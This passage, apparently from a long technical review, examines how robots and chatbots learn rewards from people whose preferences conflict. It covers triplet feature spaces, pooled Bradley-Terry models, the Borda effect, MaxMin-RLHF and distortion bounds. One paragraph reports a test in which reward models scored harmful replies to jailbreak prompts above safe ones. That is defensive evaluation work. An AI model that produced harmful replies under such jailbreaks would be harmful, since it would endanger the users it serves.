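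To compare the three methods, Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each ranked four behaviours 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated weights aligned with the true ones, averaged over the 30 rankings. The true weights are known because the users were simulated.

| Numbers per behaviour | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
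| 8 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.718 | 0.692 | 0.606 |
| 32 | 0.517 | 0.457 | 0.374 |

Information gain learned the weights best in small spaces, but CMA-ES-IG was better in large ones. CMA-ES-IG also suggested better behaviours at every size. In a 32-dimensional space, its suggestions had an average reward of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for CMA-ES and about zero for information gain. CMA-ES-IG took 5 milliseconds to prepare a query in that space, while information gain took more than 6 seconds, long enough to annoy someone waiting for the next options.

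These first simulations used an idealised space of points in a ball. Dennler and colleagues then simulated four tasks, describing each behaviour with four numbers. These numbers came from a random network for landing a spacecraft, a VAE for driving, and hand-written descriptions for designing a robot's face. For robot voices, they compressed the 512 numbers that a speech model uses to describe a speaker to four. CMA-ES-IG again suggested better behaviours than the other methods in all four tasks.

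They also conclude that CMA-ES-IG learned preferences about as accurately as the alternatives, within a margin of 0.03. But in the main table, its alignment for voices is 0.801, which is 0.051 below information gain's 0.852. The appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94 for the same comparison, which would fit the claim. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim is safer for the other three tasks.

Finally, 14 students taught two real robots. A JACO robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom, a small tabletop robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants used all three methods with each robot and ranked three movements at a time. They felt the robot adapted to them more with CMA-ES-IG than with the other two methods, and they found its suggestions easier to rank than CMA-ES's. When they ranked the methods, with 2 points for first place and 0 for last,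 CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. These are opinions about the teaching process from a small sample, and they don't establish that participants ended up with better movements.

The features for both robots came from autoencoders trained on sampled movements, four for the arm and six for Blossom. Dennler and colleagues cite CLEA but did not use its feature space in these experiments, so the results are not further evidence for CLEA. CMA-ES-IG assumes that behaviours far apart in the feature space will look different to a person. This assumption can fail for autoencoder features, as it did with the gestures for fear and excitement. CLEA's features might therefore make the suggestions easier to rank, but testing this would require running the same search with both sets of features.

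## What happens to the shared space when people's choices conflict?

CLEA records only whether a person tried each behaviour on a menu, and its triplets treat the tried behaviours as alike and the ignored ones as alike. This can go wrong if people try or ignore behaviours for reasons unrelated to their tastes, or if their tastes divide the menu differently from everyone else's. Choices unrelated to taste tend to average out over many menus, but a difference in taste recurs every time someone with that taste sees the menu.

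### What trying or ignoring a behaviour reveals

Kuri's interface listed up to a hundred options, so a participant who stopped scrolling halfway never saw the rest. Others may have misjudged a sound from its spectrogram, or skipped one they already knew from designing an earlier signal. All of these sounds count as ignored, though the participant might have liked them. Tries can be just as misleading. Dennler and colleagues report that participants tested behaviours that seemed unrelated to the signal they were designing, generally to find out what the robot could do.

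Researchers who build recommender systems have the same problem with clicks. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) points out that in a large catalogue, many items go unclicked because the user never saw them. Its algorithm separately estimates whether a user saw an item and whether the user would want it. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) adds that a click doesn't always mean the item was relevant. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) points out that university ebooks, too, may go unopened because nobody has come across them.

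In its simplest form, the idea is

P(tried) = P(noticed) × P(appealing, if noticed)

Suppose Anna would like 20 of the 100 sounds on a menu, but she looks at only 40, and 8 of those appeal to her. She tries the 8 and ignores the other 92, including 12 she would have liked but never saw. A designer who logged how far she scrolled could give the unseen sounds less weight. CLEA has no such correction, because its model of the person assigns each behaviour only a 1 or a 0. *CLARIFY*, a method that learns robot rewards from paired comparisons, does deal with people's uncertainty. It learns a space in which clearly distinguished behaviours lie far apart, then uses that space to choose pairs that people will find easier to judge.

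### Pairs of ignored behaviours

In half of its triplets, CLEA draws both the anchor and the positive from the options a user ignored, even though two ignored sounds, such as a siren and a lullaby, may not be alike. The feature space could therefore represent behaviours that appeal to few people poorly, because most users ignore all of them and the triplets pull them together whatever they sound like.

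The way CLEA samples triplets limits the damage. Suppose each person tries 10 behaviours on a menu of 100 that includes the siren and the lullaby. The chance that a single draw pulls the two together or pushes them apart depends on what the person did:

| What the person did | Effect of the draw on the two sounds | Probability per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Tried both | Pulls them together | 1 in 90 |
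| Tried one and ignored the other | Pushes them apart | 1 in 450 |
| Ignored both | Pulls them together | 1 in 8,010 |

One person who tries the siren but not the lullaby pushes the two sounds apart as strongly as 18 people who ignore both pull them together. If nobody tries both, the push outweighs the pull once only about 5% of people try exactly one. Below that, the two sounds may drift together merely because they are unpopular.

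Dennler and colleagues respond to the worry about curiosity by arguing that seemingly unrelated explorations still indicated what other users would like, since features learned from 25 people worked for 42 others. This shows that the choices contained enough information to learn useful features, but not that the stray choices helped, because the researchers never trained a version without them. Stray choices could plausibly help, since someone who tries five alarms to hear how loud the robot can get has grouped the alarms correctly, even if she wants none of them.

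### Nine people against one

Real differences in taste are harder to average away. Suppose a robot with a tail has a menu of sounds and movements. Nine people want a dog-like robot, so they try the bark and the tail-wag and ignore the chime. The tenth, Eva, has poor eyesight and wants signals she can hear, so she tries the bark and the chime and ignores the tail-wag.

With the bark as anchor, the nine triplets require the tail-wag to be closer to the bark than the chime is, by at least the margin α. Eva's triplet requires the opposite. Let t be the difference between the two squared distances:

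t = d(bark, chime) − d(bark, wag)

The bark-anchored loss for all ten people is then

9 · max(0, α − t) + max(0, α + t)

With α = 0.1, it takes these values:

| t | Loss from the nine | Loss from Eva | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Between −α and α, raising t reduces the nine people's loss nine times as fast as it increases Eva's. The combined loss is lowest at t = α, where the nine people's triplets are fully satisfied and Eva's falls short by 2α.

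A larger minority would not necessarily move the minimum. If six people held the majority view and four held Eva's, the minimum would still be at t = α. The loss works like a majority vote between the two groupings, whereas an average would move towards Eva's view as more people agreed with her. With five people on each side, the loss is the same everywhere between −α and α, so other triplets and the network's starting weights determine where t ends up.

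The terms with other anchors need not conflict. The nine triplets' tail-wag-anchored terms require the tail-wag to be closer to the bark than to the chime. Eva's chime-anchored term requires the chime to be closer to the bark than to the tail-wag. Both hold if the bark lies between the other two, for example if one feature puts the tail-wag at −0.3, the bark at 0 and the chime at 0.44. The only remaining loss is then about 0.2, from Eva's bark-anchored term, and no arrangement can have a lower total.

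### Wrong distances and lost distinctions

This space has the wrong distances for Eva, since it puts the bark closer to the tail-wag than to the chime. A personal reward can still serve her if it gives the single feature a weight of 5. The chime then scores 2.2, the bark 0 and the tail-wag −1.5, so the sounds she can hear rank above the tail-wag. A weight of −5 reverses the order and puts the chime last, as the other nine would want. Eva and the others can therefore share the feature even though they disagree about which behaviours are alike.

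If the space gave the bark and the tail-wag the same position, no reward could help Eva, just as none could help the light sleeper. The bark-anchored loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on t. It is still 0.2 if the bark and the tail-wag coincide and the chime lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from them. Only Eva's chime-anchored term penalizes merging them, by rising from 0 to 0.1. That is enough to keep three behaviours apart, but it may not be enough when a network has to describe thousands of behaviours with a few numbers.

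This shortage occurs in recommender systems, many of which describe each user and each item with a short list of numbers and predict ratings from the two lists. For example, suppose ninety users like only ten popular films and ten other users like only ten different films. If each list has one number, the predictions with the smallest squared error match the ninety users' tastes perfectly but give a rating of zero to every film the other ten users like. With two numbers per list, the system can represent both groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) makes a related argument about systems that fill in missing ratings using as few features as possible. When a minority is small and the system has seen few of its ratings, the simplest solution can be to set the ratings of its preferred items to zero.

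But even a space that keeps a minority's features can serve that minority badly. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated users who liked a minority topic and one mainstream topic equally. Over 99% of their recommendations came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% when the system used their true preferences. The system had placed the minority items far from all the others, and the single list of numbers representing each user could not be close to both the minority items and the mainstream ones.

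Eva would have a similar problem if she liked the bark best. The bark lies between the tail-wag and the chime, and a weighted sum of one feature always scores highest at one end. She would need either another feature or a more flexible reward, which would take more of her choices to fit.

### Allowing more than one kind of similarity

Eva and the other nine are each right about some kind of similarity. A bark resembles a tail-wag in being dog-like and a chime in being audible. Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, keep such judgements apart by giving each kind of similarity, c, its own mask, a list of weights m_c that multiplies the differences between features before the distance is computed:

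D_c(x, y) = ‖m_c · (Φ(x) − Φ(y))‖

Suppose the features are dog-likeness and audibility, so that the bark is (1,1), the tail-wag (1,0) and the chime (0,1). The mask (1,0) makes the bark and the tail-wag identical, while the mask (0,1) makes the bark and the chime identical. All three behaviours still have different positions in the underlying space.

Veit and colleagues tested this on photographs of shoes, which can be alike in type, intended wearer, heel height or fastening. They generated 200,000 training triplets for each kind of similarity from labels on the photographs, then measured how often each method got new triplets wrong:

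| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One space for all triplets | 23.72% |
| Four separate networks | 11.35% |
| One network with four learned masks | 10.73% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the single space had still learned a good deal from contradictory triplets. The network with masks did better than the separate networks, even though those had far more parameters. *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons* (Zhang, Maji and Tomioka, 2015) found the same pattern earlier, with data that included crowd workers' comparisons of birds. Learning the different kinds of similarity jointly worked better than learning a separate space for each or pooling them all in one space.

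Conflicting triplets also damaged the features themselves. Veit and colleagues froze most of each network and trained a new final stage to recognise 30 shoe brands. Accuracy was 54.00% with the original network, 53.67% after training with masks, and 49.08% after training with a single space. A personal reward can only reweight features that survive training, so this loss matters more to someone like Eva than a few wrong distances do. However, most of the information survived, and the mixture was extreme, with four kinds of similarity in equal numbers.

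The masks depend on knowing which kind of similarity each triplet expresses, and CLEA's menus don't record this. Amid and Ukkonen (2015), in *Multiview Triplet Embedding*, treat it as hidden and give each object a position in several maps, so a triplet needs to hold in only one of them. *Towards Latent Attribute Discovery From Triplet Similarities* does this with a neural network, which computes each triplet's loss in several candidate spaces and updates only the one that fits best. With two spaces, the nine people's triplets could shape one and Eva's the other, so nobody would be outvoted. But extra spaces can also fit mistakes, because a careless answer needs to match only one of them.

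Experiments with crowd workers suggest that people judge similarity by different criteria. In *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed 80 workers sets of three coloured digits and asked which two were most alike. Another 80 compared photographs of dogs. The researchers assumed that a worker who disagreed with the majority was using a different criterion, or view, rather than making a mistake. Their network learns a space for each view and estimates how much weight each worker gives to each view.

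For the digits, a network with one view correctly predicted 45.8% of new answers, and a network with two views predicted 69.4%. For the dogs, the figures were 34.5% and 48.8%. Guessing would get a third right, so one view was barely better than guessing for the dogs. The one-view network grouped the digits by number and lost their colours, while the two-view network kept both. Part of the gain could come from the larger network, but a third and a fourth view each added less than two percentage points for the dogs.

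People switch criteria, so knowing who answered isn't enough to tell which one they used. Lu and colleagues also gave more weight to whichever view made a particular triplet easy. For example, a worker who usually looks at shape may still pair two red digits if all three shapes are different. Without this adjustment, accuracy on the digits fell to 61.3%. *Context Embedding Networks* (2017) describes a similar effect, where the other images on display can draw a worker's attention to a particular attribute. A CLEA menu could have this effect too. Someone might group the bark with the chime on a menu full of movements, but with the howl on a menu full of sounds.

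If people differ only in how much weight they give to each feature, one space can serve them all. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found, for example, that people's weights varied continuously along a shared direction from abstract to figurative. At one end of the range, the weight had the opposite sign from the population's, so those people disagreed with the majority along that direction.

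### Triplets with and without names

Another way to keep conflicting tastes apart is to use annotator identity when building the triplets. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, compared triplets built with and without it. Their method, P3L, starts from a network trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings of simulated robots and vehicles, then uses a triplet loss to train a further layer that condenses the network's output into features.

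In the version with identity, the anchor and the positive are two behaviours one annotator preferred in separate comparisons, and the negative is a behaviour a different annotator preferred. In the anonymous version, the anchor and the positive are two copies of one recording with different amounts hidden, and the negative is another recording. Its triplets don't use people's preferences, just as Kim and colleagues kept labels out of the network that produced their walking robots' features.

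CLEA falls between the two because it discards names, but all the behaviours tried on one menu still come from one person. It also takes its negative from that person's menu, which avoids a conflict that arises in P3L's identity triplets when different people like the same thing. Suppose Anna and Cara both prefer the howl. A triplet could then have Anna's bark as anchor, her howl as positive and Cara's howl as negative. The anchor is equally far from both howls, so the loss is α in every feature space. CLEA's triplets conflict instead when people group behaviours differently.

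Both versions of P3L then turn preferences into a reward in the same way:

1. For every comparison in the data, subtract the rejected behaviour's features from the chosen one's.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to extract a few directions from these differences.
3. Keep each direction w_i and its opposite, −w_i, as candidate lists of weights.
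4. Ask a new user to make some choices, and weight each candidate by how well it explains them.

With σ standing for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, the weight k_i on each candidate is proportional to

exp(average of log σ(w_i · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected))))

The user's reward is the weighted sum of the features under the combined list Σ k_i w_i.

Opposite preferences cancel in a pooled reward but not in the shared space. When Anna chooses the bark over the chime, the difference is (1,−1), and when Ben chooses the chime, it is (−1,1). These differences average to zero, but all their variation lies along the line between them, so the analysis identifies what Anna and Ben disagree about. If a new user chooses the bark, the candidate that scores barks higher gets a weight of 0.80 and its opposite gets 0.20. However, a disagreement involving few people produces little variation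 and could be lost if the designer keeps too few directions. Kalra and colleagues list having to fix the number of directions in advance as a limitation.

They compared P3L with a single reward model and with variational preference learning (VPL), which uses annotator identity to infer a hidden description of each user. The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's choices, averaged over users and five training runs:

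| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, 3 goals | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching arm, 4 goals | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid, 5 goals | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen, 2 tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Kitchen, 3 tasks | 53.2% | 51.4% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen, 4 tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

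On this measure, knowing who made each choice seems to matter little for the reaching arm and only moderately in the kitchen. The anonymous version does far better than the single reward in most tasks, so it is possible to learn features for conflicting tastes without knowing who holds them.

The policies trained on these rewards give a different picture. In the four-task kitchen, each user wanted a robot arm to do one particular thing:

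| What the user wanted | Accuracy, anonymous | Task success, anonymous | Accuracy, with identity | Task success, with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.6% | 17.8% | 79.1% | 52.6% |
| Move the kettle | 69.3% | 0.4% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Flip the light switch | 67.3% | 0.2% | 77.6% | 99.8% |
| Turn on the top burner | 76.4% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 38.4% |
| Average | 72.2% | 4.6% | 78.4% | 66.1% |

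A six-point gap in accuracy became a gap of more than sixty points in task success. Anonymous P3L predicted the burner user's choices best of all but never turned on the burner. VPL succeeded more often than anonymous P3L, 10.3% of the time, but only for the user who wanted the microwave opened, and never for the other three.

Accuracy measures whether a reward ranks pairs of existing recordings correctly. A policy is trained to find behaviour that earns a high reward, and small errors in the reward can lead it to the wrong behaviour. Kalra and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the gap, and annotator identity may not fully explain it. Only the version with identity used preferences to train the features, and the two versions also condense recordings differently. A fairer test of the value of identity would include triplets that use preferences without comparing annotators, as CLEA's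 do.

The gap was smaller elsewhere. For the reaching arm, the average reward was 31.7 with identity, 28.6 without it, 20.4 for VPL and 16.7 for the single reward. On the highway, personalisation lowered the score of the user who cared only about avoiding collisions, from −6.3 under the single reward to −11.0 under P3L with identity and −20.5 under the anonymous version. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few varied examples of careful driving.

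They also left each of the arm's four users out of the training data in turn, then adapted to that user with 30 choices. Accuracy averaged 100% with identity and 94.3% without it, but each user had only 15 test choices. The features learned from three users therefore also worked for a fourth with a different goal, as CLEA's did for new students.

A program generated the choices in these experiments, and each simulated user cared about exactly one goal. In the harder tasks, new users had to supply far more choices than the 10 to 20 that Shenfeld and colleagues needed, with 180 in the four-task kitchen and 250 for the humanoid. The appendix describes a kitchen training set in which each of 2,400 pairs has one label for every possible preferred task, or 9,600 labels in all. Every preference therefore had the same number of labels, so the kitchen results don't show how P3L would treat someone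 in Eva's position.

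## What does a single reward model learn when users disagree?

In Kalra and colleagues' four-task kitchen, a single reward model predicted new users' choices only slightly better than guessing. To help explain why, we can work out which reward the Bradley-Terry model assigns when the pooled choices come from people who want different things.

### Averaging people's choices

Suppose nine users have Anna's weights and one has Ben's, and each of them chooses between a bark and a chime equally often. An Anna picks the bark with probability 0.881 and Ben picks it with probability 0.119, so the bark's share of the pooled choices is

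0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805

Call this share p, and let g be the amount by which the model scores the bark above the chime. Fitting the model means choosing g to minimise

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − p, so the minimum is where σ(g) = p. The model therefore reproduces the pooled share exactly, and it assigns everyone the same gap of log(0.805/0.195), or 1.42, in favour of the bark. The error is small for an Anna, whose own gap is 2, but the sign is wrong for a Ben, whose gap is −2. With equal numbers of Annas and Bens, the model's gap would be zero.

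*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same averaging for any number of groups. Each group counts in proportion to its share of the data, which may differ from its share of the population. If Ben answered nine times as often as each Anna, he would count as much as all nine Annas combined.

Training a policy can then magnify the majority's advantage. The best policy under RLHF plays each behaviour x with a probability proportional to

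π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from it. If the starting policy barks half the time and β = 1, the trained policy barks 80.5% of the time, just as often as people chose the bark. With β = 0.2 it barks 99.9% of the time, and Ben almost never hears a chime. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward can grow in the same way.

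### Telling disagreement from noise

A share of 0.805 could come from nine Annas and one Ben, from ten identical people who each have a gap of 1.42, or from a population in which 80.5% always choose the bark and the rest never do. If each person answers once and nobody records who answered, no algorithm can tell these populations apart.

Linking two answers from each person can distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose everyone answers the bark-or-chime question twice. An indifferent person repeats their answer with probability 0.5. In an equal mix of Annas and Bens, each person repeats their answer with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.79. The designer needs a record of which answers came from the same person, but doesn't need anyone's name.

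Halpern and colleagues describe similar results for rewards that are weighted sums. With one comparison per annotator, we cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or whether annotators are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole mix of preferences. The two questions should probably differ, because people may repeat an answer only because they remember it. How long someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

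### Why the compromise option can win

With two options, the model can always reproduce the pooled share, but with three or more, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all the shares at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what the model learns from data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, which is each option's average share of wins against the other options.

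Suppose 60% of users rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers according to their ranking, and each pair comes up equally often:

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Most users prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, yet the fitted model gives B the highest reward. It predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time.

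Changing B's reward changes the model's predictions for every comparison that includes B. At the best fit, B's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, and the same holds for A and C. If B's reward were no higher than A's, the model would predict that B beats C no more often than A does and beats A at most half the time, so B's predicted total could not exceed A's. Since B actually won more often than A, its reward must be higher. This proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any reward.

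Pooling therefore differs from majority rule. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours such widely acceptable options, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. They also report that many developers replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority label before fitting the model, which would make A the winner in this example.

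Whether B wins also depends on which other options people compared. Without C, A wins. A also wins if the data include three near-copies of B, because B only ties with its copies, which lowers its score to 0.58, while A still beats every other option 60% of the time. This is a practical problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the size of the region closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one weight between them. This requires a trustworthy measure of distance between responses, so a good shared feature space could help even a system with one reward for everyone.

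Annotators can exploit the Borda rule too. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people this incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Losing the strength of preferences

Suppose 75% of users prefer A to B by 1 unit of reward and 25% prefer B to A by 10. The share of pooled choices that go to A is

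0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.00005 = 0.548

The single reward model therefore scores A above B. The average of people's rewards points the other way:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75

B is better by 1.75 units on average. The reward model doesn't learn this because the logistic function is almost flat at a gap of 10. The minority already choose B practically every time, so their choices would look the same if they preferred it by 100 units.

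Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which saves the majority a minor inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

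In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, people always choose the option they like better, and an option's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in different people's preferences. So a person's favourite among a hundred sounds adds the same amount to its score whether they like it slightly or vastly more than the next one. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This roughly means that no option can be more divisive than another, and the Pell Grant breaks this condition. The researchers also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

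It is not clear that an algorithm should recover the strength of people's preferences, since a large gap between two options may reflect how consistently someone chooses rather than how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a range of rewards

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the range for option a is a normal distribution with mean m_a and standard deviation s_a. The model then predicts

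P(a chosen over b) = N((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. An option that some people love and others hate should get a large s. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. Both yield a measure called r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between options. The rest comes from hidden context.

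Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The data given to the model didn't show which instruction applied. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without labels.

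The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. The second version of their method did so in 32.1% of cases, but this fell to 13.4% when they scored each reply near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

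This method works around the problem of anonymous data but does not solve it. With equal numbers of Annas and Bens and only two sounds, the means are equal and the formula gives one half whatever s is, so we can't tell from the data how divided people are. Comparisons with other options can help, but a large s may still reflect careless answers as well as conflicting tastes. Also, the hidden context in the experiment was an instruction with two known values, which is simpler than a population with many different preferences.

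### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues describe their main result as an impossibility theorem for aligning a system with diverse preferences through one reward. They divide the population into groups and assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of features. Their first step, Lemma 1, concerns the weights:

‖w* − w_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − q_u) / (4D)

The symbols mean the following:

- w_u is the list of weights that reproduces the choices of group u, and w* is the list that reproduces everyone's pooled choices.
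- q_u is group u's share of the data.
- D is a limit on the size of the features, so that ‖Φ(x)‖ ≤ D for every behaviour x.
- ε measures how unusual group u is. The distance between two groups is the total variation between their choice probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Take some reference group j, measure the distance from u to j, and subtract the largest distance from any other group to j. The result is ε, and the lemma requires it to be positive.

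The proof has two steps. First, group u's probabilities must differ from the pooled probabilities by at least ε(1 − q_u), because the pooled probabilities are an average over the groups. Second, a large difference in choice probabilities requires a large difference in weights, because a small change in weights can only change the probabilities a little.

The lemma assumes unlimited data and a w* that reproduces the pooled choices exactly. Such a w* may not exist, as the example with A, B and C showed.

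For Ben among nine Annas, the distance between the two groups is 0.76. The Annas are the only other group, so they are the reference group and ε is also 0.76. With D = 1 and q_u = 0.1, the lemma gives a lower bound of 0.17 on the difference in weights. The true difference is at least 2.4, because the gap between bark and chime has to move from −2 to 1.42, so the bound holds but is far from tight.

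Theorem 1 turns the difference in weights into a loss for the group. Let F_u(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under group u's weights, minus β times its divergence from the starting policy. The alignment gap is the difference between F_u for the group's own best policy, π_u, and F_u for the policy trained on the pooled reward, π*. The theorem, as printed, is

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π*) ≥ λ ε(1 − q_u) / (64 β² L D²)

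λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of the features' squares and products, and λ is zero if some feature is redundant. L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that a policy may assign to any response. The theorem requires c to be above zero.

The exact bound is doubtful. The proof needs the square of the distance in Lemma 1, which would give ε²(1 − q_u)² and L², but the printed result has ε(1 − q_u) and L. Correcting either term makes the guaranteed loss smaller.

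The main conclusion survives, because for this objective the alignment gap has an exact value:

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π*) = β · KL(π*, π_u)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The gap therefore disappears only if the pooled policy is the group's own best policy. With β = 1 and a starting policy that plays both sounds equally often, Ben loses 1.24 units and each Anna loses 0.02. With equal numbers of Annas and Bens, each person loses 0.43.

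So one reward cannot give two groups their own best policies when those policies differ. No single policy could, however it was chosen, and that includes the maxmin policy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose as a remedy. A single reward can still be useful despite the theorem. Nine of the ten users in this example lose almost nothing, and if people disagree only slightly, everyone's loss is small.

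### Losing average satisfaction

A more modest standard is whether pooling does well for users on average. To test this, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use distortion, a measure from voting theory. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy a method produces. They put each person's utility for each option between 0 and 1, and assume a person chooses a over b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). The larger κ is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer.

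Some distortion is unavoidable. Take κ = 5, and suppose 20% of users have utility 1 for a special option and 0 for all others. The remaining 80% have utility 0 for the special option and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority nearly always choose the special option, while the majority's preference is so weak that they often choose it too, so the pooled choices split almost evenly between any two options. The special option has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but anonymous comparisons don't reveal which option is special.

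Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

For κ = 5 this is 2.53, so no method can promise more than 39% of the best average utility. Their results for large κ are as follows:

| Method | Policy free to choose any option | Policy must stay near its starting point |
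|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |
| RLHF | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

Nash learning trains a policy so that, on average, people prefer its responses to those of any other permitted policy at least half the time. It never fits a reward. Its guarantee is the best possible, but it applies to averages and doesn't protect minorities. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning always chooses A, the last choice of 40% of users.

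The exponential result for RLHF requires a strange situation, in which the policy can hardly ever produce the option that dominated the comparisons. Take κ = 10 and three options:

| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pooling users' choices can also favor a tiny minority over nearly everyone else. Suppose almost everyone chooses c over either a or b, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because one user strongly prefers b. If c appears in comparisons more than about 20,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted model gives b a higher reward than a. A policy that can rarely produce c then ends up producing b, although a's average utility is 500 times b's.

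Data in practice are unlikely to be this lopsided. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the starting policy. But they point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, also fits one Bradley-Terry model to many people's votes and, by design, compares new and highly ranked models more often. Its ranking could therefore depend partly on which models are selected for comparison.

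More information about annotators can reduce these losses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that a single policy serves different types of user best when it is trained on their average reward, which pooled comparisons don't determine. They study direct methods, which train a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward first. Even minimal information about annotators improves the result, and full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy. But they prove that even with full feedback, no direct training loss both uses data efficiently and is guaranteed to find the best policy given enough data.

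### Overruling a unanimous preference

A single reward model can rank two options wrongly even when all users agree on which is better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) tests reward learning against axioms, which are minimal conditions that any reasonable way of combining preferences should meet. One axiom, unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry model meets this condition if it can give each option any reward, but may violate it if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

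Four sounds are enough to show how. Their features are dog-likeness and clarity. Everyone gives clarity a weight of 0.1, while 75% of users give dog-likeness a weight of 1 and 25% give it −1. Everybody always chooses the sound they prefer, and each pair comes up equally often:

| Sound | Features | Reward for the 75% | Reward for the 25% | Fitted single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chime | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
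| Clearer chime | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.035 |
| Muffled bark | (1, −1) | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.70 |
| Muffled howl | (3, −1) | 2.9 | −3.1 | 1.39 |

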